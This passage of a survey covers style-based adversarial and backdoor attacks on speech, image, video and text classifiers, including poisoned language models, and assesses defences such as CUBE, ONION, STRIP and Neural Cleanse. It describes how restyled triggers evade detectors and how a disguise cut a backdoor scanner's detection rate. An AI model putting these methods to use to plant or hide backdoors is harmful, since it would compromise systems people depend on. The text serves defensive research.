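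### Searching a voice's prosody from outside

In *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023) attacked speech systems by changing prosody, the melody, stress and timing of speech. They used a speech generator to say a sentence and adjusted its prosody until the system made the intended error. They tested this black-box attack, which uses only the system's outputs, on five transcription systems and two speaker-recognition systems. Listeners found the results more natural than clips from attacks that add limited noise.

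*From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) repeated the SMACK attack on 500 Common Voice recordings, with DeepSpeech2 as the target, and succeeded on 87.6% of them. SMACK's developers had reported 88.3%. A similar result from another group makes the success rate more believable, but the new test used the same ageing recogniser as Jin and colleagues did.

*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) tested SMACK clips made to fool Google's transcription service and found that they also worked on other companies' commercial systems. Some worked for a time on Samsung's assistant Bixby. The survey also points out a limitation: the clips sound like ordinary speech, and anyone nearby can hear them. They would blend into a podcast, where people expect someone to be talking, but spoken commands from a speaker in a quiet room would attract attention even if nobody suspected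 altered prosody.

Jin and colleagues object that this kind of search determines the style, so the attacker can't offer a customer a particular one. They instead start from a style the customer picked and try to stay close to it. This gives the attacker a better cover story but probably leaves fewer ways to cause the error.

### Stains that serve two purposes

Faint noise on a real road sign is too subtle for a camera to capture reliably, so an attacker needs a large, visible change. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) made this change look like wear and tear, with examples that put stains, snow and discoloration on a stop sign.

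They used the third design and minimised the style and the error in one sum:

L = (L_style + L_content + L_smooth) + λ L_adv.

L_style compares Gram matrices, as in Gatys and colleagues' method for paintings, so that the altered area resembles a chosen picture of stains. L_content keeps the network's internal representation of the object close to the original, and L_smooth penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. L_adv falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong label. The resulting stains still look like stains, but their shape is optimised to mislead the model. A mask confines the change to an area the attacker chooses.

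Raising λ gives the error more weight relative to the disguise. The earlier proof for the weighted sum of style and content applies here too. At the true minimum, a higher λ can't make the error term worse or the disguise better.

In a test on 2,000 photographs, raising λ from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the attack's success rate by up to 20 percentage points. Enlarging the stain from 40×40 pixels to as much as 120×120 increased it by up to 40 points. An attacker can therefore strengthen the attack by enlarging the stain as well as by raising λ, which makes the stain less convincing. People may accept a larger stain more readily than a less convincing one.

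For the human study, the researchers tried to make the model give 150 photographs specific wrong labels, such as "entertainment centre" for a mailbox. They raised λ for each photograph until the attack worked. They built the attacks on one copy of the VGG-19 network and aimed them at a separately trained copy, which is easier than attacking a network of unknown design.

| Attack | Successes out of 150 | Judged "natural and realistic" |
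|---|---|---|
| Camouflage | 122 | 80.7% |
| Noise of at most 16 levels out of 255 | 132 | 77.3% |
| Conspicuous patch | 101 | 19.0% |

The judgements came from 130 people, who saw one picture at a time and made 1,953 choices. The patch is clearly the worst. The difference between camouflage and noise could easily be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of about 1.5 points. Duan and colleagues claim only that camouflage is as stealthy as the noise, and the figures support this for the successful attacks that people saw.

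The study included no unaltered photographs for comparison, so 80.7% is hard to judge. If people call 82% of ordinary photographs natural, the camouflage looks almost as natural as an ordinary photograph. If they call 98% natural, the camouflage loses about one "natural" rating in six. The comparison matters because raters can be strict, as the video study described below shows.

The camouflage has its clearest advantage in printed attacks. The researchers used a phone to photograph printed patterns from various angles and distances. In one scene, they tried to make the model classify tree bark as a street sign. Noise worked only when it could change pixels by up to 128 levels, half the full range, which made it obvious. In another scene, with a sports shirt, noise failed even at that level. The camouflage worked in both scenes, as bark texture in the first and a printed logo in the second.

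Some of the digital examples leave the object untouched and change only its surroundings. Changing a price tag beside a revolver made the model classify the revolver as "toilet tissue", and changing the posters on a wall made it classify the minivan parked in front as a traffic light. Inspecting the revolver or the minivan would not reveal the attack. Duan and colleagues present these as individual cases, which don't show how often such attacks work.

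### Borrowing a video's own colours

Video platforms use classifiers to screen uploads, and an attacker may want a banned video to pass as harmless. *StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) restyles whole videos for this purpose and then adds noise. It selects styles with colours close to those already in the video.

The attack reduces the first frame to three main colours and does the same for every candidate style picture. It then picks the picture s with the smallest total distance between the two sets:

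s\* = argmin_s Σ_i Σ_j ‖φ_i(video) − φ_j(s)‖,

where φ_i and φ_j are the main colours, placed in a colour space that fits human vision better than red, green and blue values do. For a targeted attack, the choice also favours pictures that the classifier already assigns to the target class.

Restyling each frame separately would make the video flicker, so the method shifts the previous frame to follow the movement in the scene and penalises differences between it and the current frame. Finally, it searches for noise of up to 5% of the pixel range. The attacker sees only the classifier's top label and its confidence, and uses repeated queries to learn which changes help.

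Cao and colleagues compared this with the same attack without restyling, so the difference shows what the style contributes. These are the results for C3D, a standard video classifier, on 100 videos from UCF-101, a collection of short clips of human actions:

| Attack | Targeted: success | Average queries | Untargeted: success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 62% | over 209,847 | 100% | 24,202 |
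| Restyle, then add noise | 100% | 65,066 | 100% | 3,811 |

Restyling also reached a 100% attack success rate with a second classifier and a second dataset. More than half of the restyled UCF-101 videos fooled C3D before the attack added any noise. However, the 100% rates depend on allowing up to 300,000 queries per video. A platform would probably notice an account that submitted 65,000 versions of one clip, whatever the clip looked like.

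In a separate test on 50 videos, 25 from each collection, targeted attacks on UCF-101 needed an average of 77,642 queries when styles were chosen only for their closeness to the video's colours, compared with 52,285 for random styles. Taking the target class into account as well reduced the average to 44,096. In untargeted attacks, styles with close colours needed fewer queries than random styles (2,228 against 2,837), so the less noticeable style was also more effective there. Cao and colleagues judged the appearance of these variants from examples, such as a random style with strange colours and textures.

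Allowing the noise to change pixels by up to 20% of their range instead of 5% cut the average number of queries for targeted attacks on C3D from 65,066 to 6,553, but a second video became faintly visible in the result. This happens because a targeted attack starts with a video of the target class and works back towards the restyled one, and with a looser limit it stops while some of the starting video is still there.

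In an online human study, 160 participants gave positive ratings for naturalness to 51% of the attacked videos and 57% of the clean ones. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Cao and colleagues conclude that the attack keeps videos comfortable to watch. However, a result this close to the threshold is weak evidence that the attacked and clean videos look equally natural. The low score for clean videos also suggests that the original footage was poor or that the raters were hard to please, and either would make an edit harder to notice.

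A second test asked people which of two videos was real. They identified the attacked video correctly in 32% of responses and picked the wrong one in 31%. They thought both were real in 25%, thought neither was in 4%, and couldn't decide in 8%. This is the better evidence, because people who did choose were right only about half the time. Calling the videos "imperceptible to human eyes", as the paper does, still goes too far. The test shows that people couldn't tell which version was edited, but they may well have noticed that the colours differed.

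### A curve for strength against similarity

Most of these studies report one or two settings, which isn't enough to show how quality falls as strength rises. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, varied a single setting and measured both sides. Their attack encodes a photograph, adds random noise in t\* steps and removes it in the same number of steps with a diffusion model. Before that, it briefly retrains the model on that one photograph to minimise

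α L_adv + β L_dist,

where L_adv rewards a wrong answer from the classifier and L_dist penalises distance from the original pixels. The attacker doesn't choose a named style such as sunset or watercolour. The diffusion model redraws the picture's detail, and more steps erase more of the original for it to redraw.

The paper proves a limit on the change. With probability at least 1 − η,

‖z − z₀(t\*)‖² ≤ σ² (Cσ² + d + 2√(−d log η) − 2 log η),

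where z is the encoded original, z₀(t\*) the result after t\* steps, d the number of values in the code, C a bound on the model's predictions and σ² the amount of noise, which grows with t\*. This is a ceiling on the damage. A higher ceiling allows larger changes but doesn't force them, so the formula can't establish the trade-off by itself.

As Xue and colleagues raised t\* from 2 to 10 in increments of two, the success rate against MobileNet-v2, a small classifier, went up and the SSIM between the altered picture and the original went down. They used 8 steps for their main results. The experiment covers one classifier and measures stealth by SSIM, which can fall as far for redrawn grass that nobody minds as for a distorted face.

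### Carrying an attack over to another model

An attacker without access to the target model can build the attack on a stand-in and hope it also works on the target. Restyling can help the attack transfer even when the finished picture shows no new style. Liang and Xiao (2023) found in *StyLess* that ordinary noise attacks come to depend on how the stand-in responds to style as the search goes on, which makes them less likely to work on other models. They countered this by randomly changing the style statistics inside the stand-in during the search. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead calculated the noise from many restyled copies of the picture. They had to adjust the restyling tool first, because some copies misled the stand-in without any noise. In both methods, the final picture is the original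 with limited noise added, so sample quality depends only on the noise.

When the style change is itself the attack, it may not transfer to other models at all. Xue and colleagues used MobileNet-v2 to build several attacks, including ColorFool and ReColorAdv, which are older and mainly change colours, and DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model. They tested the attacks on CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which had trained on far more varied data. CLIP had to choose among 1,000 labels, while LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures, only had to identify whether a picture belonged to its correct category.

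| Pictures | Errors by CLIP | Errors by LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 30.6% | 6.9% |
| ColorFool | 34.2% | 6.5% |
| ReColorAdv | 34.8% | 7.1% |
| DiffAttack | 54.1% | 12.9% |
| TRAIL | 69.0% | 24.0% |

Recolouring had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5, although the same recoloured pictures had fooled MobileNet-v2 65% of the time with ColorFool and 97.8% with ReColorAdv. TRAIL did much better, but its raw figures include pictures that the models got wrong even without the attack. Assuming those stayed wrong, TRAIL caused new errors on about 55% of the pictures that CLIP had recognised and 18% of those that LLaVA-1.5 had. LLaVA's figures may be lower partly because it was asked an easier question.

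Xue and colleagues tested two models that were already old at the time: CLIP, from 2021, and a small, 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, from 2023. The results show that an attacker can fool a general-purpose vision model without access to it, but they are a poor guide to how often this would work on the much stronger models in use in 2026.

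## Detecting and neutralising restyled samples

A defender can screen the training data, examine the trained model, or alter inputs before they reach the model. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues include 32 defences for image classifiers. Five screen data before training, three change the training itself, 18 work on a finished model, and six act on inputs at the time of use. These methods measure different things, so a sample that passes one check may fail another:

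| Check | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspection | Time, and ideally many samples side by side | Garbled words, odd phrasing, visible edits | Familiar styles, inaudible changes |
| Quality threshold | A score for each sample | Noise, distortion, broken grammar | Clean sound or fluent text in a rare style |
| Test for unusual style | A reference set of ordinary samples | Pitch, colour or vocabulary far from the norm | Any property the test doesn't measure |
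| Clustering of internal features | The whole dataset and a model | Separate groups under one label | Styles close to ordinary samples of that label |
| Test of the trained model | The model, and usually some clean samples | A planted output, or an abnormal response to changes | Triggers of a kind the test doesn't search for |

If an attacker converts a recording of "yes" into another speaker's voice, an annotator still hears "yes" and accepts the label. A quality predictor may even rate the clip above the real recordings, because voice converters can clean up sound. But a backdoored model can respond to the voice only if its internal features differ between clips with and without that voice. A defender with access to those features can look for the difference without knowing in advance that the voice is the trigger.

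### A filter on 10,000 samples

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 samples, of which 100 are poisoned, and a filter scores each sample for unusual style. The defender sets the threshold so that it flags 1% of clean samples. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the clean average, and the share of poisoned samples caught is

Φ(s − 2.33),

where s is the number of standard deviations by which the style raises the score, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

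| Shift in the score | Caught, 1% threshold | Caught, 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 9 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| 2 standard deviations | 37 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| 3 standard deviations | 75 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| False alarms among 9,900 clean samples | 99 | 495 |

At three standard deviations, 43% of the 174 flagged samples are poisoned. At one standard deviation, the figure is 8%, and 91 poisoned samples remain in the dataset.

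The example assumes that every poisoned sample moves by the same amount, that the poisoned scores are as spread out as the clean ones, and that the defender has enough data known to be clean to set the threshold. Real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution does. The score also has to move in the expected direction. If the filter flags poor sound but conversion improves the sound by one standard deviation, the filter catches practically none of the poisoned clips.

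An attacker can also plant more samples in a weaker style, as in the rhythm experiments. If the attacker in the example plants 400 samples at one standard deviation instead of 100 at three, the filter misses about 363 instead of 25.

Counting the flags under each label recovers some of what the threshold misses. Suppose there are ten labels with 1,000 samples each, and all 100 poisoned samples share one label. The filter flags about ten samples under each ordinary label. Under the attacker's label, it flags about 84 if the restyling shifts samples by three standard deviations and about 18 if it shifts them by one. A count of 84 is obvious, while 18 justifies a closer look, although at least one of ten clean labels would reach 18 by chance about one time in eight.

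### Groups inside one label

A classifier turns each sample into a list of internal features before it picks an answer. Spectral signatures, one of the defences in BackdoorBench, compares these lists within a label. It computes their average h̄ and finds v, the direction in which they vary most. Each sample i gets the score

score(i) = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²,

and the defender removes the samples with the highest scores.

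This works when the poison is the main source of variation under the label. Measure distance in standard deviations of the features, let ε be the poisoned share of the label's samples, and let Δ be the distance between the average poisoned and the average clean sample. The variance along the line between the two averages is then

1 + ε(1 − ε)Δ².

With one poisoned sample in eleven, as in the 5% attacks on film reviews, the variance is 1.74 for Δ = 3 and 1.08 for Δ = 1. Ordinary differences between samples can produce more variance than the poison does at Δ = 1. For example, if half the clips under a label have high voices and half have low ones, and the two groups lie 1.5 apart, the variance across them is 1.56. The defender would therefore find the poison at Δ = 3, but at Δ = 1 the method would sort the clips by pitch and discard clean recordings.

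Another detector in the benchmark, Beatrix, compares Gram matrices of the features. Gatys and colleagues used the same kind of matrix to describe a painting's style, so the method should be well suited to detecting triggers that change the whole picture.

CUBE, a defence for text classifiers, groups the training texts by their features and removes the outliers. You and Lowd tested it on film reviews at 5% poisoning, along with BadActs and MDP, two defences that act when the classifier is in use. BadActs pulls unusual internal activations back towards the range that clean texts produce. MDP hides parts of a text and measures how much the model's representation changes, using a few known texts for comparison. The table gives the success rate of each attack, with each older attack listed just above the single trait that You and Lowd derived from it.

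| Trigger | No defence | CUBE | BadActs | MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | 95.7% | 95.2% | 60.9% | 80.2% |
| Emphasis on 3D visuals | 72.0% | 26.0% | 36.4% | 49.6% |
| Fixed grammar | 80.6% | 22.0% | 40.5% | 38.6% |
| Short, choppy sentences | 99.8% | 32.0% | 44.6% | 68.5% |
| Biblical style | 99.6% | 6.0% | 42.7% | 78.3% |
| Old-fashioned diction | 99.7% | 43.5% | 79.5% | 87.1% |
| Tweet style | 95.9% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 37.0% |
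| Informal language and slang | 97.3% | 38.9% | 71.3% | 83.0% |
| Plain paraphrase | 10.9% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Conversational tone | 83.3% | 20.2% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

CUBE eliminated the tweet-style attack, but the attack that used only informal language and slang still succeeded 38.9% of the time. A full register changes many features at once, so its samples probably form a tighter, more distant group than samples with a single trait.

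The 38.9% is an average over five training runs, and because You and Lowd report only averages, it may hide large differences between the runs. Two runs in which CUBE did nothing and three in which it removed the backdoor completely would give the same average. A defender who trains only one model would then get either full protection or none.

CUBE did almost nothing against the inserted phrase, the trigger that human annotators spotted most easily. It fully neutralised the tweet-style texts, more than half of which the annotators missed. A defender who uses both checks would therefore catch attacks that either one alone would miss.

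You and Lowd conclude that single traits are generally harder to defend against than the attacks they came from, except for the inserted phrase. The success rates after defence support this, but some traits also had higher rates before it. BadActs removed 55% of the starting success rate for short, choppy sentences and 50% for the fixed-grammar attack, so the trait was proportionally slightly easier to counter. The gap for old-fashioned diction is real, since that trait and the attack it came from both succeeded nearly every time without a defence. The paper's tables differ slightly on this trait's success rate, giving 43.5% or 45.3% under CUBE and 87.1% or 90.4% under MDP.

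You and Lowd tested twelve traits on news, with "world" news as the attacker's label. CUBE, which relies on clustering, cut the attack success rate to 22% or less for eight traits but had no effect on three. One of those three was political terminology used to convey conflict, which succeeded 96.5% of the time without CUBE and 96.8% with it. World news is full of political terms and conflict, so texts with this trait probably sit among clean texts with the same label. The style was distinctive enough for the model to learn but not for CUBE to separate. BadActs reduced the same attack's success rate to 17.3%.

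### Patterns that only show up in frequencies

Frequency analysis splits a sound or picture into waves of different lengths and measures the strength of each. It can expose a regular pattern too faint to notice at any single point.

Suppose a fine chequerboard added to a 224×224 picture shifts neighbouring pixels in opposite directions by 2 levels out of 255. Every pixel contributes to the same wave, so the pattern's strength at that frequency is 2 × 50,176, or about 100,000. Random changes of ±2 spread over all frequencies and typically reach only 2 × √50,176, or about 450, at each, which makes the chequerboard 224 times stronger at its own frequency.

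A warm tone of 20 levels changes only the average colour, the zero-frequency component, so an analyst looking for unusual fine patterns would find nothing. Attackers can also smooth an added pattern to avoid this kind of detection. According to the references in BackdoorBench, one of its frequency-based detectors comes from the same paper as LF, an attack that gets around the detector by keeping its trigger to low frequencies.

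Frequency analysis is more useful for detecting the tools that apply a style. Neural decoders often enlarge a picture in fixed steps and leave a faint repeating pattern. A sunset filter that uses such a decoder may be detectable from its texture even if its colours look natural. The same traces appear in photographs edited with similar software for innocent reasons.

For speech, averaging over many clips can bring out an effect that is hard to find in any one of them. The ripple from a 10-millisecond chorus, for example, repeats every 100 Hz, and on a logarithmic scale it adds to the spectrum of the speech:

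log |Y(f)| = log |X(f)| + log |1 + α e^(−2πifd)|,

where X is the spectrum of the original clip, Y that of the altered clip, d the delay and α the loudness of the copy. The first term differs from clip to clip and the second stays the same. Averaging over a label therefore smooths out the words and voices and leaves the ripple.

If α is 0.25, the ripple spans 4.4 decibels. If one "yes" clip in ten carries it, it spans only 0.44 decibels in the average over all the "yes" clips. If clips differ by about 10 decibels at any given frequency, the average of 400 clips is uncertain by 0.5 decibels, which is enough to hide the ripple at one frequency. But the ripple repeats 80 times below 8,000 Hz, so a search for the repetition can combine evidence from many frequencies. The harmonics of a low voice also repeat about every 100 Hz, so the defender should compare "yes" with other words from the same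 speakers. A real chorus effect varies its delay, which blurs the ripple and makes it harder to find.

Spectral averages cannot reveal the delay trigger of Xiong and colleagues, which changes only timing.

### Why fluent text passes

Wei and colleagues compared the average perplexity of their restyled texts with that of texts containing an out-of-place word or sentence. The restyled texts scored much lower on both general questions and support tickets. They conclude that a perplexity filter would remove most of the inserted triggers but miss the restyled texts, but they didn't report how many samples an actual threshold would catch.

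They did report such figures for ONION, a defence that checks each word separately. It removes the word, recalculates perplexity and flags the text if the improvement is large enough. They ran it on two collections with two language models, so each trigger has four results:

| Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1.5–3.0% |
| Inserted letters "cf" | 78.5–83.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 8.0–10.0% |
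| Biblical | 0.0% |
| Legal | 0.0–0.5% |
| Structured | 0.0–1.0% |
| Shakespearean | 0.5–6.5% |
| Poetic | 0.0–6.5% |
| Informal | 1.5–11.0% |

ONION flagged biblical texts less often than clean ones, because removing one archaic word, such as "betwixt", from a sentence full of them doesn't make the rest much more predictable. It also usually missed the inserted sentence, because removing a word makes that sentence less fluent.

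A filter could flag samples with unusually low perplexity as well as those with unusually high perplexity. Language-model rewrites are often more predictable than what people type, and among messy support tickets that predictability might be the best sign that a sample was restyled. The filter would also flag form letters and messages from customers who had used a writing assistant.

### Testing a finished model

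A company that downloads a model may never see its training data, so it has to test the model itself. Neural Cleanse, one of the defences in BackdoorBench, does this for image classifiers by trying to reconstruct a trigger. For each label y it looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets where the pattern covers the picture, that together minimise

L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), y) + λ Σ |m|,

where f is the model, L is low when the model answers y, and λ penalises large masks. A label that needs a much smaller mask than the others is suspicious. For a sticker on a road sign, a small mask is enough. A photo filter changes every pixel in a way that depends on the pixel's original value, and no small patch does the same. The search may then find nothing unusual about the attacker's label.

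STRIP tests an input by making several altered copies, for example by blending it with other samples, and checking whether the model's answer stays the same. A sticker often survives blending, so the answer hardly changes, but a style weakens when half the blended sample is in an ordinary style. In You and Lowd's tests on film reviews, an attack using old-fashioned diction still succeeded 99.5% of the time under STRIP, compared with 99.7% without it. The attack also succeeded at least 97% of the time against ONION and two other methods that look for telltale words or insert rare ones.

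A scanner can look for the attacker's output and ignore the trigger. Wei and colleagues tested one that tries to recover the planted text from compromised language models, and it found the right text in 91.4% of 360 trials. Restyling gave the attacker no protection, as the scanner's rates for the six styles ranged from 82.5% to 97.5%, compared with 80% for the inserted letters. A simple disguise unrelated to style then lowered the overall rate to 31.9%, with little effect on how well the attacks worked. The scanner had also reported a harmless memorised text as a backdoor in a clean model. A negative result from such a scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, and a positive one needs checking.

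### What clean-up costs ordinary users

A defender who can't find the poisoned samples can try to remove the style from every input instead. This affects honest users too. You and Lowd measured both sides for triggers taken from biblical style on three collections:

| Collection | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | None | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| | BadActs | 79.5% | 87.5% |
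| | CUBE | 43.5% | 93.8% |
| | MDP | 90.4% | 94.3% |
| News | None | 99.4% | 93.7% |
| | BadActs | 9.1% | 90.7% |
| | CUBE | 10.3% | 93.5% |
| | MDP | 57.1% | 93.2% |
| Blog posts | None | 99.5% | 54.6% |
| | BadActs | 98.9% | 53.9% |
| | CUBE | 51.1% | 54.4% |
| | MDP | 97.6% | 54.7% |

BadActs changes the model's internal activations, and it causes the most extra errors on honest text. Suppose ten of every 10,000 film reviews submitted to the classifier contain the trigger. BadActs would stop about two of the ten attacks and cause roughly 700 extra errors on honest reviews. On news, it would stop nine attacks and cause about 300 extra errors. This may be worthwhile if a successful attack is far more harmful than an ordinary mistake, but it doesn't seem worthwhile for film reviews.

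CUBE lowered accuracy by less than a point in all three collections, because it removes training texts and does not alter users' inputs. RAP instead inserts rare words into each input. When You and Lowd tested it against full biblical style on news, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 70.4% and the attack still succeeded every time.

All three defences did poorly on blog posts. The clean model was right only 55.2% of the time, so its features probably separate even ordinary posts badly and give a defence little useful information.

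#### Speech

Jin and colleagues propose "de-stylization" as a defence for speech recognisers. A converter would change everything except the words into one standard style before the recogniser received the clip, overwriting the attacker's changes to pitch or rhythm. They say this would ensure accurate transcription, but they didn't test it.

Jin and colleagues' listeners gave converted speech lower ratings, which hints that conversion degrades it, but a recogniser's accuracy doesn't depend on how pleasant a clip sounds. Word error rate on converted speech would be more relevant, but they don't report it. Rhythm is the harder problem, because a converter that imposes a standard rhythm still has to keep the durations that distinguish one word from another. De-stylization also can't help a speaker-identification system, because it would remove the properties that the system needs.

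If the model has learned traces of the attacker's converter, as in *Fake the Real*, a defender who passes every clip through that same converter could sometimes activate the backdoor on clips from honest users.

Simpler processing takes less computation. Xiong and colleagues note that filtering, resampling and compression can disrupt triggers but may also make ordinary speech harder to recognise. Their own trigger mainly delays sound near 4,000 Hz. Limiting the audio to telephone range, which also weakened the speaker-activated backdoor, cuts off frequencies above about 3,400 Hz. This should remove most of the delayed sound, but also most of the energy in an "s". Setting every clip to the same volume is simpler still, but it can weaken only triggers that depend on loudness.

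#### Text

Paraphrasing every input in plain language would remove "betwixt" and "thou" from a support ticket, but neither You and Lowd nor Wei and colleagues tested this defence. You and Lowd's annotators did rate 20 plain paraphrases by Llama 3 against the original film reviews, giving averages of 3.91 out of 5 for meaning and 3.70 for grammar and style. Readers therefore noticed some loss even from a capable model that wasn't trying to add a style. Llama 3 also had the advantage of being told whether each review should be positive or negative, which a defender's paraphraser would have to work out from the text.

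Paraphrasing also leaves a recognisable style. Several attacks described earlier used plain rewrites by a language model as the trigger. If the attacker and the defender use the same model, the defence adds the trigger to every clean ticket. Paraphrasing the training data as well would help, because clean and poisoned texts would then share that style and the trained model would be less likely to link it to one label.

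#### Images

Compression works well against faint added patterns but poorly against colour shifts. JPEG divides a picture into 8×8 blocks, splits each block into waves and rounds their strengths. At quality 50 with the standard settings, it rounds the strength of the finest brightness wave to a multiple of 99. The ±2 chequerboard contributes only about 13, so in a smooth patch of sky it is rounded to zero and disappears. JPEG stores the average colour of the same patch to within about one level, so a warm tone of 20 levels remains almost unchanged.

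Adding noise to a picture and rebuilding it with a diffusion model, as one tool for removing artists' cloaks does, also tends to preserve overall tone better than fine detail. Noise with a standard deviation of 50 levels typically shifts the average of a 64×64 patch by less than one level. The defender may therefore lose small print while leaving the attacker's colours in place. A trigger made of brushwork or texture is more likely to be removed.

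Standardising colour does remove a simple filter. For each colour channel, subtract the picture's average μ and divide by its standard deviation σ. If the attacker has multiplied the channel by a positive number a and added b, the result is

(ax + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ,

which is exactly what the unaltered picture would give. The filter vanishes unless it pushed some pixels past the darkest or brightest possible value. The defender has to standardise the training pictures too, and the model loses all information about overall colour. A stop sign that fills the frame would no longer be especially red. Filters that mix the channels, or that treat bright and dark areas differently, also leave a remainder.

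#### Adversarial examples

Light processing may work better against restyled adversarial examples than against backdoors. Jin and colleagues' style search stops at its first success, so its results probably lie close to the boundary between two transcripts, and a small change in the sound could push many of them back across it. But an attacker who knows about the processing can include it in the search and continue until it finds a clip that still works after processing.

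### Legitimate styles that set off alarms

A filter for unusual style can also flag honest speakers who sound unusual. Suppose the dataset in the filtering example also includes 200 honest clips from speakers with a rare accent, and the accent raises the score by two standard deviations. The filter flags about 74 of these clips, almost the same as the number of poisoned clips it catches at three standard deviations. If the defender deletes everything flagged, the group loses 37% of its recordings, and the recogniser will probably make more mistakes on that accent.

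Wei and colleagues' results with ONION point to the same problem in writing. On general questions, it flagged 7% to 11% of texts in informal style, compared with 1.5% to 2% of clean ones. It flagged none of the biblical texts. A language model had rewritten the informal texts, but ONION would presumably flag people's casual writing too. It may flag dialects and second-language English even more often, because the language models that compute perplexity have learned mostly from standard English.

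The effects that worked well as speech triggers are ordinary tools in music. Guitars go through distortion and chorus, and most studio vocals have some reverberation. A filter built for spoken commands would flag much of a rock album. A test for unusual colour would similarly flag photos in a wedding photographer's house style or photos edited with a phone app.

A better test checks whether a style is concentrated under one label. When someone with a rare accent contributes to a dataset of spoken commands, they record "yes", "no", "stop" and the other words, so the accent appears under every label. Four hundred honest clips in one style, spread evenly over 30 words, would put about 13 under each, whereas a clean-label attacker targeting "yes" needs all 400 under that word. The attacker could hide this concentration by adding restyled clips of other words with their correct labels, but those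 clips would weaken the backdoor.

The comparison works poorly where style and label belong together. Distorted guitars help to identify heavy metal, for example, and a genre classifier ought to learn that. Similarly, beach photographs contain more sunsets than office photographs. In these cases, a person who knows the subject has to decide whether the link makes sense. A reviewer should in any case listen to or look at the flagged samples before anyone deletes them, ideally alongside a few unflagged samples from the same contributor.

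### Where the sample came from

Some attacks, such as those that use unedited recordings, leave no trace in the sample. A record of who supplied each sample, when, and what software processed it can still reveal them. For the emotion attack with false speaker labels, the original recording log would have shown who was really speaking.

Contribution records can also expose an attacker whose clips all sound normal. Speakers in Warden's collection contributed an average of 40 clips each, but only about 1.5 clips of "yes". An attacker who needs 40 poisoned clips, as in the smallest guitar-effect attacks, could submit them all with an ordinary total, but 40 clips of "yes" from one person would be highly unusual. If the organisers accepted at most five clips of any word per contributor, the attacker would need at least eight accounts. Those accounts would be easier to spot if they all opened in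 the same week and submitted only one word.

Records of where samples came from also make a partial discovery more useful. Turner and colleagues' check for false labels found only about 20 of 100 poisoned images. If all 100 had come from one account, a defender who recognised those 20 could have traced them to the account and removed the other 80 without detecting anything odd about them.

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and a person who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures there. To detect this, the collector can store a hash of each picture, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Comparing hashes at download reveals any replacement. This check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as those a site has compressed again, and it doesn't detect pictures that were already poisoned when the collector first saved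 them.

The same precautions apply to finished models, since the supplier may be the attacker, as in Wei and colleagues' scenario. Without having to guess which style might be the trigger, a company could refuse models with hidden configurations, or compare the files it receives with a version the original developer has published.

Some cameras and photo editors can attach a signed editing history to a file, showing which program changed the picture and whether anyone has altered it since. Most files still have no such history, so a missing one is weak evidence about any individual picture. A valid signature doesn't rule out an attack either, because an attacker can restyle a photograph in ordinary software and sign the result.
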